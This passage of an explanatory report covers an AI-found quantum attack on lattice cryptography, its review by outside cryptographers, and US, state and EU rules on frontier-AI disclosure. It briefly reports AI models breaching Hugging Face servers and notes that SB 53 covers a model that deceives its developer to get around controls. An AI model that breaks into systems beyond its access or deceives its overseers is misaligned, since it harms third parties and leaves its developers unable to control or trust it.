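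Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. A typical quasi-polynomial running time for a problem of size *n* is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, which is 2¹⁰⁰ steps when *n* is 1,024. For the same *n*, an exponential method might need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, and a method that takes *n*³ steps would need 2³⁰. An attack can therefore be a great advance in theory but still be far from practical.

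Anthropic's proofs are written for Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Anyone with the files can confirm that the theorems follow from their assumptions without trusting Anthropic or Claude. Lean can't check whether a theorem threatens the systems people use, so human experts had to assess that. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), an outside panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break either US standard. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards.

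The other warning came from US officials, who in the same week urged a faster switch because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's.

Readers could check almost nothing about the second warning. They could see that two governments took it seriously, but not what the discoveries were or how soon an attacker could use them. The secrecy is easy to justify, because a working attack on current encryption would expose far more people than an attack on one browser. The officials also gave advice that organisations could follow without seeing the evidence.

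The two warnings were easy to confuse. Someone who had heard only that AI had found an attack on lattice encryption might wrongly delay adopting the new standards just as officials were asking people to hurry. The panel's published assessment was the best available source for correcting that mistake.

### What developers have to disclose

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. Most of the public disclosure duties begin when a developer offers a model to others.

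| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025 for companies that sign |
| Public documents | Safety framework; a report with each new model the developer deploys | Largely the same as California | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
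| Internal use | Framework must cover it; summaries of risk assessments go to the state, normally every three months | Largely the same as California | Risk assessment covers development, for models bound for the EU market |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Largely the same as California | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

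California's law has the most extensive rules on models kept inside the company, but it exempts the summaries about internal use from public records requests. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the original for five years.

SB 53 probably would not have forced OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Neither state law specifically requires a developer to publish how much AI is speeding up its research, so Anthropic could legally have withheld METR's findings from the public.

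The EU's AI Act also has a gap. It applies to models on the European market, but its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely internally, provided they are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A research prototype could meet those conditions until it broke into someone else's servers.

In the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, and three other proposals, none of them law by 4 December, would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act cites the Hugging Face breach, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.
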